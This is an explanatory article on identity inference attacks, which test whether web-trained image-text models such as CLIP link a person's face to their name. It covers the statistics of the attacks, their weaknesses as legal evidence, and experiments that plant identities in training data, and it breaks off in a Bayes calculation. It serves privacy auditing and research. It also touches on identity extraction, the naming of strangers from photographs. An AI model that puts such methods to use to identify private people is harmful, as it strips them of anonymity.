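# Identity inference attacks on web-trained image-text models

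## How an image-text model can come to know a face

An identity inference attack tests whether an image-text model, a model that learned from images paired with text from the web, has connected a particular person's face with their name. The tester needs photographs of the person, their name, and a way to query the model. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues introduced the test in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) and tried it on CLIP, the main example of such a model. Security researchers use "attack" for any procedure that extracts information about training data from a model, whatever the intent. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people run the test on themselves to find out whether a company trained on their photographs without asking. They also point out that image generators such as Stable Diffusion build on CLIP, so whatever CLIP has stored about people may spread to other systems.

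### Learning from captions

Older computer vision systems learned to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and adding a category meant labelling more pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that instead learned to match images with their accompanying text, using 400 million image-text pairs collected from the web.

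CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller versions). The CLIP score of an image *x* and a text *z* is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{score}(x,z)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(z)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(z)\rVert}$$

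The top line multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the embeddings' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, an image with the embedding (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96, with a caption at (4, 3), and 0 with a caption at (4, −3).

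Training runs in batches. With four image-caption pairs in a batch there are sixteen possible combinations, four of them true and twelve false, and the training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the true combinations score higher and the false ones lower. For image *i* the quantity to be minimised is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\,c_{ij}}}$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of image *i* with caption *j*, and *s* is a positive multiplier that the model also learns. The same sum runs the other way, from each caption to all the images.

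Training against false combinations of image and text probably pushes the model to learn names. Suppose a batch contains thirty portraits of smiling women outdoors. The words "smiling woman outdoors" fit all thirty and can't distinguish between them, but a name fits only one. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, in which such near-duplicates must be common. An encoder that places a face close to the right name gets a lower error than one that captures only the general description.

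After training, the same score can be used to classify pictures into categories that nobody defined in advance. A user writes "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a dog", scores a picture against both, and takes the higher. To get probabilities, the user multiplies the scores by *s* and applies a softmax, which makes them add up to one. If *s* is 100, a gap of 0.03 between two captions becomes odds of about twenty to one, but the captions stay in the same order. The calculation is the same whether the captions contain animals or people's names. Some caption always scores highest, even when none is correct, so a single correct name proves little and the attack repeats the test with different photographs and wordings.

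### From a club photograph to a stored link

Tamsin Orrelby, an invented person, rows for a small club. After a regatta, the club's secretary posts a picture of her holding a cup. In the alt-text, the line a website attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it, the secretary types "Tamsin Orrelby, winner of the women's single sculls". Months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the image address and the alt-text together as a training pair.

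Large public datasets grow in much the same way. *DataComp* (2023), a project on how to assemble better image-text datasets, uses CommonPool, a collection of public web images and their alt-text. According to CommonPool's documentation, the captions probably contain names, and a name may not belong to the person in the picture. If the secretary had pasted Orrelby's line under a photograph of the runner-up, the crawler would have collected that pair too.

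Training compares the picture with its own caption and a batch of others. Its score with Orrelby's caption goes up slightly, and its score with, say, "Corin Haldbeck opens the new library" goes down. With only one pair, the name could become linked to the cup or the river instead of her face. But if the local newspaper and a results page also carry named photographs of her, in other clothes and other weather, her face is what the pictures have in common, and linking the name to it reduces the error on all of them.

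Training may leave a face-name link, an association between one person's face and name in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The weights contain no list of names to look up, so the link shows only in scores. If there is a link for Tamsin Orrelby, a new picture of Orrelby at a kitchen table that was never crawled scores higher with "a photo of Tamsin Orrelby" than with the same caption carrying other names. The picture may not score higher, because the training pair was one among hundreds of millions and left too faint a trace. A person can therefore be in the training data without having left a link, and the test can only detect the link.

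### Three routes from a photograph to a name

A system can put the right name to a picture of Orrelby without any such link, so a correct answer needs some care.

One alternative is face matching, which means judging whether two photographs show the same person. This does not require knowing anyone's name. To get names, an operator must supply a labelled gallery, a set of photographs with names attached, and the system returns the name on the closest picture. Specialised face recognition works this way, and general-purpose models can also compare faces. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026), four openly available models, including Gemma4-31B and Qwen3-VL-8B, rated the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1. One sample answer, which included no names, gave a score of 0.55 and cited a shared oval face shape and high cheekbones.

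*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) shows that a model can match faces without being able to name them. The researchers took embeddings from face recognition models, which learn from faces and identity labels but never see captions, and compared them with CLIP's text embeddings for the names of 500 celebrities. The raw face embeddings did no better than guessing, which would be right 0.2% of the time, while CLIP's own image embeddings picked the right name for 88.7% of the pictures. The researchers then fitted a linear transformation, a fixed matrix that converts face recognition embeddings into CLIP's coordinates, using pairs of embeddings of the same photographs and no names. With this transformation, the best face recognition model reached 63.0% on people who were not used in the fitting. The model could already tell faces apart, but the names could only have come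 from CLIP.

The remaining route is to use clues in the image or look the person up. Orrelby may be wearing a name badge, or a screenshot may show her picture with its caption. A chat assistant with web search might find the club's page and read her name there, even if its weights hold nothing about her. The *DataComp* documentation notes that distinctive clothing may still identify certain celebrities and athletes after software has blurred their faces.

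Identity inference tests whether a model's weights link a face to a name. A sound test therefore gives the model a photo of a face and a list of names as plain text, with no labelled photographs for comparison and no lettering in the photo, such as a name on a jersey, that could identify the person.

### What the tester holds and what the tester learns

Three kinds of test have similar names in the literature, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the tester starts with.

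| Test | The tester holds | The tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | One particular item, such as the club's picture with its caption | Whether that item was in the training data |
| Identity inference | Photographs of a person and the person's name | Whether the model learned that face-name link in training |
| Identity extraction | Photographs of a person whose name the tester does not know | The name |

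Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, frame identity inference as a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that no data about the person was used in training. The alternative is that some was, such as a few captioned pictures, but the tester doesn't know which. Membership inference is the special case in which the tester specifies the exact picture and caption. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) also distinguishes membership inference, which concerns a particular sample, from identity inference, which concerns a person's data in general.

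To run membership inference, Orrelby would need the exact picture that the crawler took, and she may not know which one that was. For identity inference, a few holiday snapshots are enough, because it tests whether the model connects her face, in any picture, with her name. In both cases she already knows who she is and wants to learn about the model. Identity extraction is the only one of the three tests that can identify a stranger. It serves a spectator who photographed Orrelby at the regatta and wants to know her name. In Webster and Furon's version, the spectator either has the model choose from a long list of candidate names or uses software to generate plausible names and then checks those.

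Identity inference can itself harm privacy. A tester who sends a model Orrelby's photograph and name may be giving it a photograph it had never received. *Identity Inference from CLIP Models* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a text-only variant, for which the tester needs only the name.

### Counting the errors

A member is a person whose captioned photographs were in the training data, and a non-member is a person whose photographs were not. To measure how good a test is, researchers run it on people of both sorts and count. The figures here are invented:

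| | Test declares "member" | Test declares "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 70 | 30 |
| 100 non-members | 2 | 98 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test classifies as members, here 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies as members, here 2%.

A false-positive rate of 2% can make most positive results wrong when members are rare. With 100 members and 100 non-members, a test that finds 70 of the members and wrongly flags 2 of the others is right in 70 of its 72 positive results. Among 10,000 people of whom only 100 are members, the same test still finds 70 members but also flags 198 of the 9,900 others, so about three in four positive results are wrong. A person who wants to take a positive result to a regulator needs a very low false-positive rate more than a high true-positive rate. Webster and Furon therefore report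 how many members a test finds at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.25%.

Measuring a small false-positive rate requires many non-members. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested models trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million web image-text pairs, with 144 members but only 8 non-members, because nearly every public figure they looked up was already in the captions. With thirty photographs per person, they measured a false-positive rate of 0%, but zero errors among eight people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 31%. Webster and Furon later assembled about a thousand non-members.

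Some people may also have been misclassified, because both teams sorted them into members and non-members by searching captions for their names, and a name in a caption does not guarantee the right face in the picture. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) goes further and calls audits of public models methodologically unreliable because contaminated and unindexed training data obscure who is a member. That does not seem to be enough reason to ignore such audits, but it is a good reason to want experiments in which the researchers control the training data.

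### Fame as a scale

Almost everyone in these tests is famous, to varying degrees. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report for a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describes tests of whether the model could identify celebrities, public servants and politicians, semi-private individuals, and private individuals. Semi-private individuals are not famous but have some named photographs online, such as a local politician, an academic, or an amateur athlete like Orrelby. The distinction between semi-private and private individuals is not sharp. Hintersdorf and colleagues think that most people often upload pictures of themselves to social media along with their names.

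CLIP's training procedure treats a film star and a club rower alike, but the film star appears in more, and more varied, image-text pairs. Fame also affects which pairs are collected. The search terms used to build CLIP's training data included the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, which tilts the collection towards well-known people. A crawler that takes whatever alt-text it finds has less of that tilt. Radford and colleagues, who tested CLIP on photographs of celebrities, guessed that models would need fewer and fewer images to connect a face with a name as they grew more powerful. If they were right, later models would be able to identify progressively less well-known people.

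Rubab and colleagues measured how CLIP's accuracy at naming faces varies with a person's exposure on the web. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an old and widely used collection of face photographs from the internet, and took the number of pictures it holds of each person as a rough stand-in for exposure. CLIP chose the right name 87.1% of the time for people with 51 or more pictures, 51.3% for those with 11 to 50, 39.4% for 4 to 10, 28.7% for two or three, and 16.0% for people with only one. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that only 1,680 of the 5,749 people in LFW have two or more pictures, so most belong to the last group.

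So accuracy drops steeply but does not reach zero. The 16.0% figure is not Orrelby's chance of having a link, because LFW's compilers took their faces from news photographs. Even the people with a single picture in LFW had been in the news, and some of them may have thousands of pictures elsewhere. Evidence about people with less public exposure is scarce, partly because Hintersdorf and colleagues restricted their experiments to celebrities and people of public interest, since testing private individuals could itself violate their privacy.

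## How the attack works and what a positive result proves

Hintersdorf and colleagues test whether a CLIP model links a person's name to their face, using people like Tamsin Orrelby, the invented rower. They query the model hundreds of times with many photographs of the person, different wordings and a long list of names, and count how often the true name ranks first.

### The procedure

1. Collect photographs of the person. Hintersdorf and colleagues used up to 30.
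2. Draw up the candidate names, the true name among them. They used 1,000, made by combining popular American first names from 1880 to 2008, half of them men's and half women's, with common American surnames.
3. Write the prompt templates. They used 21, among them "a photo of X", "a person named X", "actress X" and "X at a gala".
4. Put every candidate name into one template, score a photograph against all the resulting captions, and note the name with the highest score. Do the same for the other photographs.
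5. The name noted most often wins that template.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the remaining templates and count those that the true name wins. If the count reaches a threshold, declare the person a member.

In symbols, let *x<sub>i</sub>* be a photograph, *p<sub>n</sub>* a template, *Z* the set of candidate names, and *p<sub>n</sub>* ⊕ *z* the template with the name *z* in its gap. Step 4 notes the name

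$$\hat z_{i,n}=\underset{z\in Z}{\arg\max}\ \text{score}(x_i,\;p_n\oplus z)$$

and step 5 takes the most frequent of these names over all photographs, *z*\*<sub>n</sub>. The count in step 6 is

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\left[z^*_n=z_{\text{true}}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the true name won template *n* and 0 if not, and *N* is the number of templates. The test declares "member" if *S* ≥ τ. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold τ to 1, so winning a single template out of 21 is enough.

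The tester never needs to see the weights, only the scores. Thirty photographs, 21 templates and 1,000 names make 630,000 scores, but only 21,000 different captions, most of which the tester can reuse for the next person. The variety of templates is there because nobody outside the company knows how the training captions ran, and a wording close to theirs probably brings out a link better. (A few of the 21 would do little for a club rower. "X at a gala" suits the film actors on whom the researchers tried the attack.)

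The researchers call step 5 a majority vote, but a name can win without being chosen for more than half of the photographs. If the model's choices scatter widely, a name can win a template with just two photographs out of thirty.

### Three photographs, five names, two templates

Suppose Orrelby runs a very small version of the test. Her photographs show her at a kitchen table, on a beach and at a birthday party. The names and scores below are invented, and the highest score in each column is in bold.

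| Candidate name | "a photo of X", kitchen | beach | birthday | "a person named X", kitchen | beach | birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamsin Orrelby | **0.27** | 0.24 | **0.29** | 0.24 | 0.23 | **0.26** |
| Hester Quillory | 0.22 | **0.26** | 0.23 | **0.26** | **0.27** | 0.24 |
| Bryony Astleford | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Nerys Calvendish | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
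| Petra Wexholme | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With the template "a photo of X", Orrelby's name scores highest on two of the three photographs and wins the template. With "a person named X", Hester Quillory's name scores highest on two and wins that one. So *S* is 1, and the test classifies Orrelby as a member if the threshold is one but not if it is two.

A model trained without images of Orrelby, and equally likely to choose any of the five names, would still choose hers on the first template one time in five by chance.

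If each photograph has a separate one-in-five chance of getting the right name, the chance that at least two of the three will get it is 3 × (1/5)² × (4/5) + (1/5)³, or 10.4%. Multiplying one fifth by itself gives 4%, which is the chance for two particular photographs. But all three photographs show the same woman, so their results may not be independent. If the model's choice depends on her face alone, all three always get the same name, and that name is hers one time in five. The chance of a positive result is then 20%, and a second template can raise it to as much as 40%, so Orrelby's positive result is weak evidence.

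### The chance of a win by luck

For the full-sized test, Hintersdorf and colleagues put the probability of succeeding by chance at (1/1000)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of photographs on which the model chose the true name. For ten such photographs, that is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. They conclude that false positives are highly unlikely when the tester has many photographs.

The formula is too optimistic even if the photographs are independent draws. If ties count as losses, then with thirty photographs and 1,000 equally likely names, the true name would win on a given template about three times in 10,000, nearly always with just two votes. The formula gives one in a million for two votes because it leaves out the 435 pairs of photographs that could have supplied them.

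Dependence between the photographs matters more. They share a face, an age and usually a hairstyle, so a feature that leads the model to a wrong name on one will tend to do so on the others. Extra photographs average out quirks of a single shot, such as odd lighting, but they can't remove a bias that all the shots share, and they can even amplify its effect. Suppose that a model with no link between a person's face and name still chooses the true name on 40% of their photographs and one other name on 20%, with its remaining choices spread over many names. A test with one photograph is then wrong four times in ten, but a test with thirty is wrong about nine times in ten, because the model's most frequent choice usually wins the vote.

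A safer calculation makes no assumption about the photographs. It requires the candidate names to be exchangeable, meaning that for a person the model never saw, the true name is no more likely to win than any other name on the list. At most one name can win each template, so if 1,000 names have equal chances, each has at most a 1/1000 chance of winning it, however many photographs the tester uses. With 21 templates, the chance that the true name wins at least one is therefore at most 21/1000, or 2.1%.

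The same reasoning covers other thresholds. With *N* templates and *K* exchangeable names, the true name wins at most *N*/*K* templates on average. Every false positive uses up at least τ of those wins, so

$$P(S\ge\tau)\;\le\;\frac{N}{\tau K}$$

A threshold of three lowers the upper bound to 0.7%, and requiring all 21 templates lowers it to 0.1%. If the templates mostly agree, the actual rate at a threshold of one will be closer to 0.1% than to 2.1%. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured false-positive rates below 1.8% on models they had trained themselves, which is compatible with the bound.

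Adding names is a better use of queries than adding templates. Webster and Furon compared 20 templates and 1,000 names with a single template and 20,000 names. Both designs take 20,000 queries per photograph, but the bound is 2% for the first and 0.005% for the second.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also put a demo online that lets visitors upload photographs and test eight CLIP models. After a positive result, the demo displays a statement that the person was in the training data, along with the (1/1000)<sup>*k*</sup> figure for the most successful template, without correcting for the other twenty. A visitor who was in none of the training sets and tries all eight models could have up to about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, even if names are exchangeable.

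### Names that fit faces

A first name usually indicates a person's sex, and it often suggests their ethnicity and narrows down their year of birth, since names go in and out of fashion. A face reveals much of the same information. A model trained on millions of captions can therefore learn from many Mildreds what people with that name tend to look like, and apply this to a Mildred who was not in its training data.

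Text models embed names near descriptions of the ethnic groups associated with them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) relies on this to choose names for an experiment. It starts from a dataset of more than 136,000 first names with the probable ethnicity of their bearers, compares each name's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "Arab person", and keeps the names that lie closest to one group. CLIP's text encoder is a different model, but it learned from captions that contain names and descriptions of people, so it probably picked up some similar associations.

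The number of candidate names that fit the face matters for the attack. As a rough approximation, suppose that a CLIP model with no link to the person is equally likely to pick any of the names that fit and never picks the others.

| Candidate names that fit the face | Bound with 1 template | Bound with 21 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 500 (right sex) | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| 50 (right sex, age and ethnicity) | 2% | 42% |
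| 1 (the true name only) | 100% | 100% |

Half of the names that Hintersdorf and colleagues used were men's, so for Orrelby the second row is more realistic than the first. The last row describes someone like Haruto Minazawa, an invented Japanese man with no photographs online. A tester compares his name with 999 common American names. If the model has learned which names tend to go with East Asian faces, it may choose his name for every photograph and with every template. Raising the threshold, using more photographs or adding another thousand American names would not prevent this error.

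Hintersdorf and colleagues saw at least part of the problem, since their general description of the attack suggests distractor names that are culturally similar to the true one. In their experiments, however, they drew the distractors from American names. Webster and Furon suspect that this list produces more false positives on a varied group of people, because the model may pick the right name from race or sex alone. The original experiments were unlikely to reveal this, because most of the test subjects came from a collection of actors that, by Webster and Furon's count, includes only 46 people who are not white. The tests on LAION-400M provide weak evidence against this suspicion, since the attack flagged none of the eight non-members, who were European actors and therefore a poor match for an American list.

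Psychologists have found that faces and names go together more closely than sex, age and ethnicity might suggest. Zwebner, Sellier and colleagues (2017), in *We Look Like Our Names*, reported that people and a computer could match strangers' faces to their first names more often than chance. According to PsyPost (2017), the computer was right for 54 to 64% of over 94,000 faces, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. French students could match only French names and faces, and Israeli students only Hebrew names and Israeli faces. Hairstyle alone was enough to produce the effect, and the effect appeared only for names that people used in daily life. Zwebner and colleagues concluded that people grow into the stereotype of their name, partly through choices about their appearance.

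Later work investigated the cause of the matching effect. In *Can names shape facial appearance?*, Zwebner, Miller and colleagues proposed that the resemblance develops over time and is present by adulthood. *Do We Look Like Our Siblings' Names?* notes that a family's background predicts the names it gives its children, so siblings tend to have similar types of names. It argues that if stereotypes explain the matching effect, people should also be able to match a face to the name of a same-sex sibling.

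Whichever explanation is right, a face gives some information about a name before anyone trains a model on that person, and this weakens the attack. The effect is modest, though. A success rate of 64% between two options means odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the true name. If the same odds held against each of 999 distractors, the bound for 21 templates would rise from 2.1% to about 3.7%. A list of names from the wrong country or generation would do much more harm, but a tester can avoid this by matching the distractors to the true name in sex, ethnicity and decade of birth.

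### The missing comparison

Even a careful list of names leaves a more basic objection. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a company trained a model on your data, you have to show that the test would rarely accuse the company wrongly. Orrelby would have to take the company's training set, remove her data, train the model from scratch many times, and count how often the test still flags her. Nobody outside the company can do this, because they don't know the training set and retraining a large model even once costs too much.

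The usual substitute is to run the test on other people known to be absent from the data. Zhang and colleagues object that this varies the person and keeps the model fixed, whereas the accusation calls for keeping the person fixed and varying the model. In their example, a model trained without a certain item behaves half of the time as if it had been trained on it, while every other absent item always looks absent. The item's true false-positive rate is 50%, but testing the other items gives an estimate of zero.

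People known to be absent from the training data may also differ from the person who complains. For instance, a low error rate among actors little known to English-speaking audiences may not apply to someone whose name appears widely on the web.

Zhang and colleagues do accept one kind of ranking as proof. Suppose that a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later it has the model rank the number it used among all the numbers it could have used. For any given model, at most *k* numbers can be in the top *k* places. If the newspaper drew its number at random and the model never trained on it, then the chance of finding it there is at most

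$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possibilities. No retraining is necessary, because the comparison comes from the numbers that the newspaper might have drawn and didn't. When a claimant instead gets a model to reproduce a text and tries several prompts, Zhang and colleagues arrive at an approximate bound equal to the number of prompts divided by the number of plausible outputs.

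The bound of 21/1000 for identity inference has the same form, with templates in place of prompts and names in place of outputs. Webster and Furon base their reply to the objection on this bound. They argue that a face contains little information about a name, so a model that never trained on a person should pair the two more or less at random, apart from cultural similarity. The distractor names then stand in for names Orrelby might have had, and a tester can have some confidence in a positive result without knowing who was in the training data.

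I think the reply partly succeeds because it removes the need to retrain the model and quantifies the error. But the newspaper's bound depends on two conditions, and Orrelby's case does not quite meet either.

The first condition, that the name be drawn at random from the tester's list, is not met. Orrelby already had her name when the tester wrote the list, and the tester knew both her name and her face. Whether the other names are comparable is a matter of judgement, and a tester who wants a positive result can choose distractors that make one likely.

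The second condition is that the name had no influence on the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, so the books could just as well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages all use the published name.

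For a person, this problem is partly harmless. If a fan page copies the regatta photograph with its caption, the copy is also a picture of Orrelby with her name, so a model that trained on it did train on her data. The problem remains if the training set holds only a picture of an empty boat, captioned "Tamsin Orrelby's boat". The model may then connect her name with rowing and choose it for any snapshot taken beside a river, since none of the distractors is connected with rowing. Cropping the photographs tightly to the face reduces this risk.

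False positives caused by relatives are harder to deal with. Suppose Tamsin Orrelby has a sister, Judith, a coach who looks like her, and the training data contains named photographs of Judith but not of Tamsin. If Tamsin is the only Orrelby on the list, the model may well choose her name because of Judith's face and surname. Webster and Furon found that when their extraction attack named the wrong person, the top-scoring names typically shared a first name or a surname. A tester can guard against this by adding "Judith Orrelby" and several invented Orrelbys to the list.

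### Identity inference as evidence in court

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that people who run the attack on themselves could use a positive result as evidence in court. Companies seldom publish their training data, and the researchers doubt that a company would search hundreds of millions of unsorted image-text pairs because one person asked. A test that needs only the model would give that person some evidence.

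The strength of a positive result as evidence depends on what else the court knows, because most positive results can be wrong when members are rare. It would be strong evidence if Orrelby could show that her club's website was open to crawlers when the company collected its data, and much weaker evidence for someone with no known named photographs online. If the list of names is badly matched, a positive result could provide almost no evidence in either case.

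The company will look for such weaknesses. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe how an auditor presents membership inference to a judge or jury and how the accused company responds. They found that the attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, so the company can discredit the auditor by showing how the attack performs on those cases. Identity inference is less vulnerable to this objection than a claim about one picture, because a near-copy of Orrelby's photograph is still a photograph of Orrelby. But the company could run the test on members' siblings, and a high error rate would damage her case.

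The company also has better information than Orrelby. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an owner who audits a model before release from one who contests an outsider's claim about a proprietary model and dataset. In the second case, the company can search its data for Orrelby's name and decide what to disclose, while she has only the scores.

Even a sound positive result is only evidence that a model learned from pictures of Orrelby with her name, which is a narrower claim than Hintersdorf and colleagues have in mind. It does not identify the pictures or the website they came from, or show whether anyone gave permission. If the company built its product on a CLIP model that somebody else trained, the model may have learned to link her name and face from data the company never handled. The attack therefore seems more useful as a reason for a regulator or court to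 demand the training data than as a substitute for inspecting it.

Anyone who wants stronger proof has to prepare it before the model is trained. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random strings that an owner hides in published material. They also accept watermarks and the recovery of long passages from the model. A canary for faces could be a pen name. Orrelby would write a list of 1,000 invented names, deposit it with a notary, draw one name at random and post new photographs of herself under that name only. If she tests a later model with a single template fixed in advance and counts the result as positive only when the pen name ranks first, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 1,000. Stereotypes no longer affect the calculation, because every name had the same chance of being drawn. She would have to post enough photographs to leave a link between her face and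 the pen name in the model, and the method cannot help with pictures that crawlers have already collected under her real name.

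## Experiments with identities planted in the training data

Tamsin Orrelby's pen name would give strong evidence because she decides which pictures appear under it. Researchers who train their own models have more control. They can choose which people to include and how many captioned photographs of each, then run the identity inference attack knowing whether each person is in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues did this with 200 actors and 18 CLIP models, which let them measure how detection depends on the number of photographs.

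### A hundred actors in, a hundred out

Hintersdorf and colleagues started from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of 2.8 million image-text pairs. Its makers had replaced the names in the captions with generic words, so a film star appears only as "actor". A model trained only on this dataset has almost no chance to learn anyone's name.

The actors came from FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs of 530 people. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these people (it was 91% accurate on test pictures), used it to search Conceptual Captions, and kept the 200 who appeared least often. They planted the first 100 in the training data and left out the other 100. For each planted actor, they took image-text pairs whose captions contained the actor's name from LAION-5B, a much larger web dataset.

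They then trained three CLIP architectures, each with 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 pairs per planted actor. The planted pairs numbered at most 7,500 (75 for each of 100 actors), less than 0.3% of the data. They ran the attack as described in the previous section.

Because the researchers planted the actors, they knew which ones were in each model's training data and did not have to infer this from names in captions. They could also vary the number of photographs without varying fame. In web data, people with more photographs are usually more famous, and their pictures may differ in other ways. Here the same 100 actors had 75 photographs each in one model's training data and one each in another's. The extra pairs did not make the models better in general. ViT-B/32, the least accurate architecture, scored between 14.3% and 14.7% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of picture, however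 many pairs each actor had.

### Success by number of photographs

With 75 pairs per actor, the attack found more than 95% of the members, and its average false-positive rate stayed below 1.8%. With ten pairs it found about two-thirds of the members, and with a single pair it found 24.9% of them in the ViT-B/32 model. Chance would produce a positive result at most 2.1% of the time, by the calculation in the previous section, so one photograph among 2.8 million can evidently leave a detectable trace.

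The detection rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so the first few matter most. Suppose Orrelby has three captioned pictures online, from her club, the local newspaper and a results page. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the rates for one and ten photographs gives her about a 45% chance of detection, if a club rower's pictures work as well as an actor's and the model is like those in the experiments.

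Testing with more photographs of a person also helped, especially when the model had trained on few pictures of them, but the gains became small beyond about twenty test photographs. For ViT-B/32, extra test photographs made little difference once an actor had more than ten pairs in the training data.

Hintersdorf and colleagues repeated each attack twenty times with different random selections of photographs, and the rates barely changed. This shows that the choice of photographs hardly matters, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of people, because every repetition used the same 200 actors. If 25 of 100 members test positive, the rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35% (a 95% confidence interval). A false-positive rate of 1.8% means that fewer than two of the 100 non-members tested positive on average, and two errors among 100 people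 are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%.

### Unfamiliar names and repeated photographs

Conceptual Captions leaves out people's names, which makes membership clear but the test unusual. The 100 planted names were probably almost the only full names in the training data, so nearly all the distractors were names the models had not been trained on. A model might have learned to associate a planted name with portraits in general and then chosen it for any face. That would count as a true positive even though the model had not linked the name to a particular person. Researchers could check for this by adding the other 99 planted names to the list of candidates, but Hintersdorf and colleagues report no such check. Detectors that start from a name alone, which other researchers have tested on similar planted data, do not use the person's face.

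False positives are also likely to be rarer here than in practice, because the models had hardly any names from which to learn how people with a given name, such as Mildred, tend to look. The 1.8% is therefore best read as a result for favourable conditions.

The models were also small and weak. The three architectures averaged around 14%, 19% and 21% on ImageNet, against 63% to 73% for the models trained on LAION-400M that Hintersdorf and colleagues attacked in the same paper. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a stronger model may be better at telling faces apart but usually learns from far more data. If the proportion of the data matters, a single photograph among 2.8 million pairs is equivalent to about 143 among 400 million, which would mean a fairly well-documented person in a web-scale dataset. If the absolute number matters, it is equivalent to one photograph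 there too. The experiment can't show which matters because the size of the dataset never changed.

Each model also went through its training data fifty times, so even an actor planted with one photograph appeared fifty times with the same picture and name. Such repetition is normal for CLIP. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, give 32 passes as the usual setting of OpenCLIP, the open-source training software that Hintersdorf and colleagues used. It is less normal for large language models, many of which train on most of their text about once. *Position* (2026), a paper about how language models change during training, reports that genuine verbatim memorisation requires repetition, and that membership inference barely beats guessing on Pythia, a family of language models that trained for close to a single pass. Reciting a text is more demanding than linking a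 face to a name, but the 24.9% figure should not be assumed to hold for a model trained on the photograph once.

Training a model repeatedly on one picture of a person also has a different effect from training it on many pictures of that person. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two. They invented 100 people, made pictures of them with an image generator, and taught their names to Gemma 3, an openly available model that accepts images and answers in text. They tested the model on new pictures of the same people. When it trained repeatedly on one picture per person, its accuracy fell after about 25 passes because it was fitting those pictures too closely. When every pass used a new picture of each person, accuracy became high and did not fall.

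This suggests that several different photographs of Orrelby would create a more useful link than one photograph that many websites copy. However, Wen and colleagues may have measured links to attributes rather than faces. They generated the pictures of each invented person from a list of attributes that included hair colour, clothing and background, so the model could learn that a name belongs to someone with pink hair and a scarf on a beach. When the researchers taught it names from written descriptions alone, without pictures of the people, it still named about 35% of the pictures correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 names, so attributes alone can account for a good part of the success.

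The two studies also differ on the effect of model size. Wen and colleagues found that larger versions of Gemma 3 recalled names better, while Hintersdorf and colleagues saw no noticeable difference among the models they trained on planted identities. Hintersdorf and colleagues covered a narrow range of small models, so the results need not conflict.

The choice of actors as subjects also limits the experiment. Actors have many clear photographs, often in similar poses and with professional lighting, and a new publicity picture may closely resemble an old one. Someone whose only captioned picture is an unclear snapshot would be harder to identify. The planted and test pictures both came from the web, and Hintersdorf and colleagues describe no check for copies between the two sets. With one planted photograph, a copy among the thirty test photographs could add one vote for the true name, and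 two votes are sometimes enough to win a template.

### What a result means for someone with few photographs

A person who runs the attack already knows the result and wants to know whether their data was in the training set. The answer depends on how likely membership was beforehand. If that prior probability is π, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

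$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Among 1,000 people like Orrelby, each with a 10% chance of being in the training data, about 100 would be members. If each member has only one captioned photograph there, the attack finds about 25 of them and misses 75, at a true-positive rate of 24.9%. At a false-positive rate of 1.8%, it also flags about 16 of the 900 non-members and clears 884.

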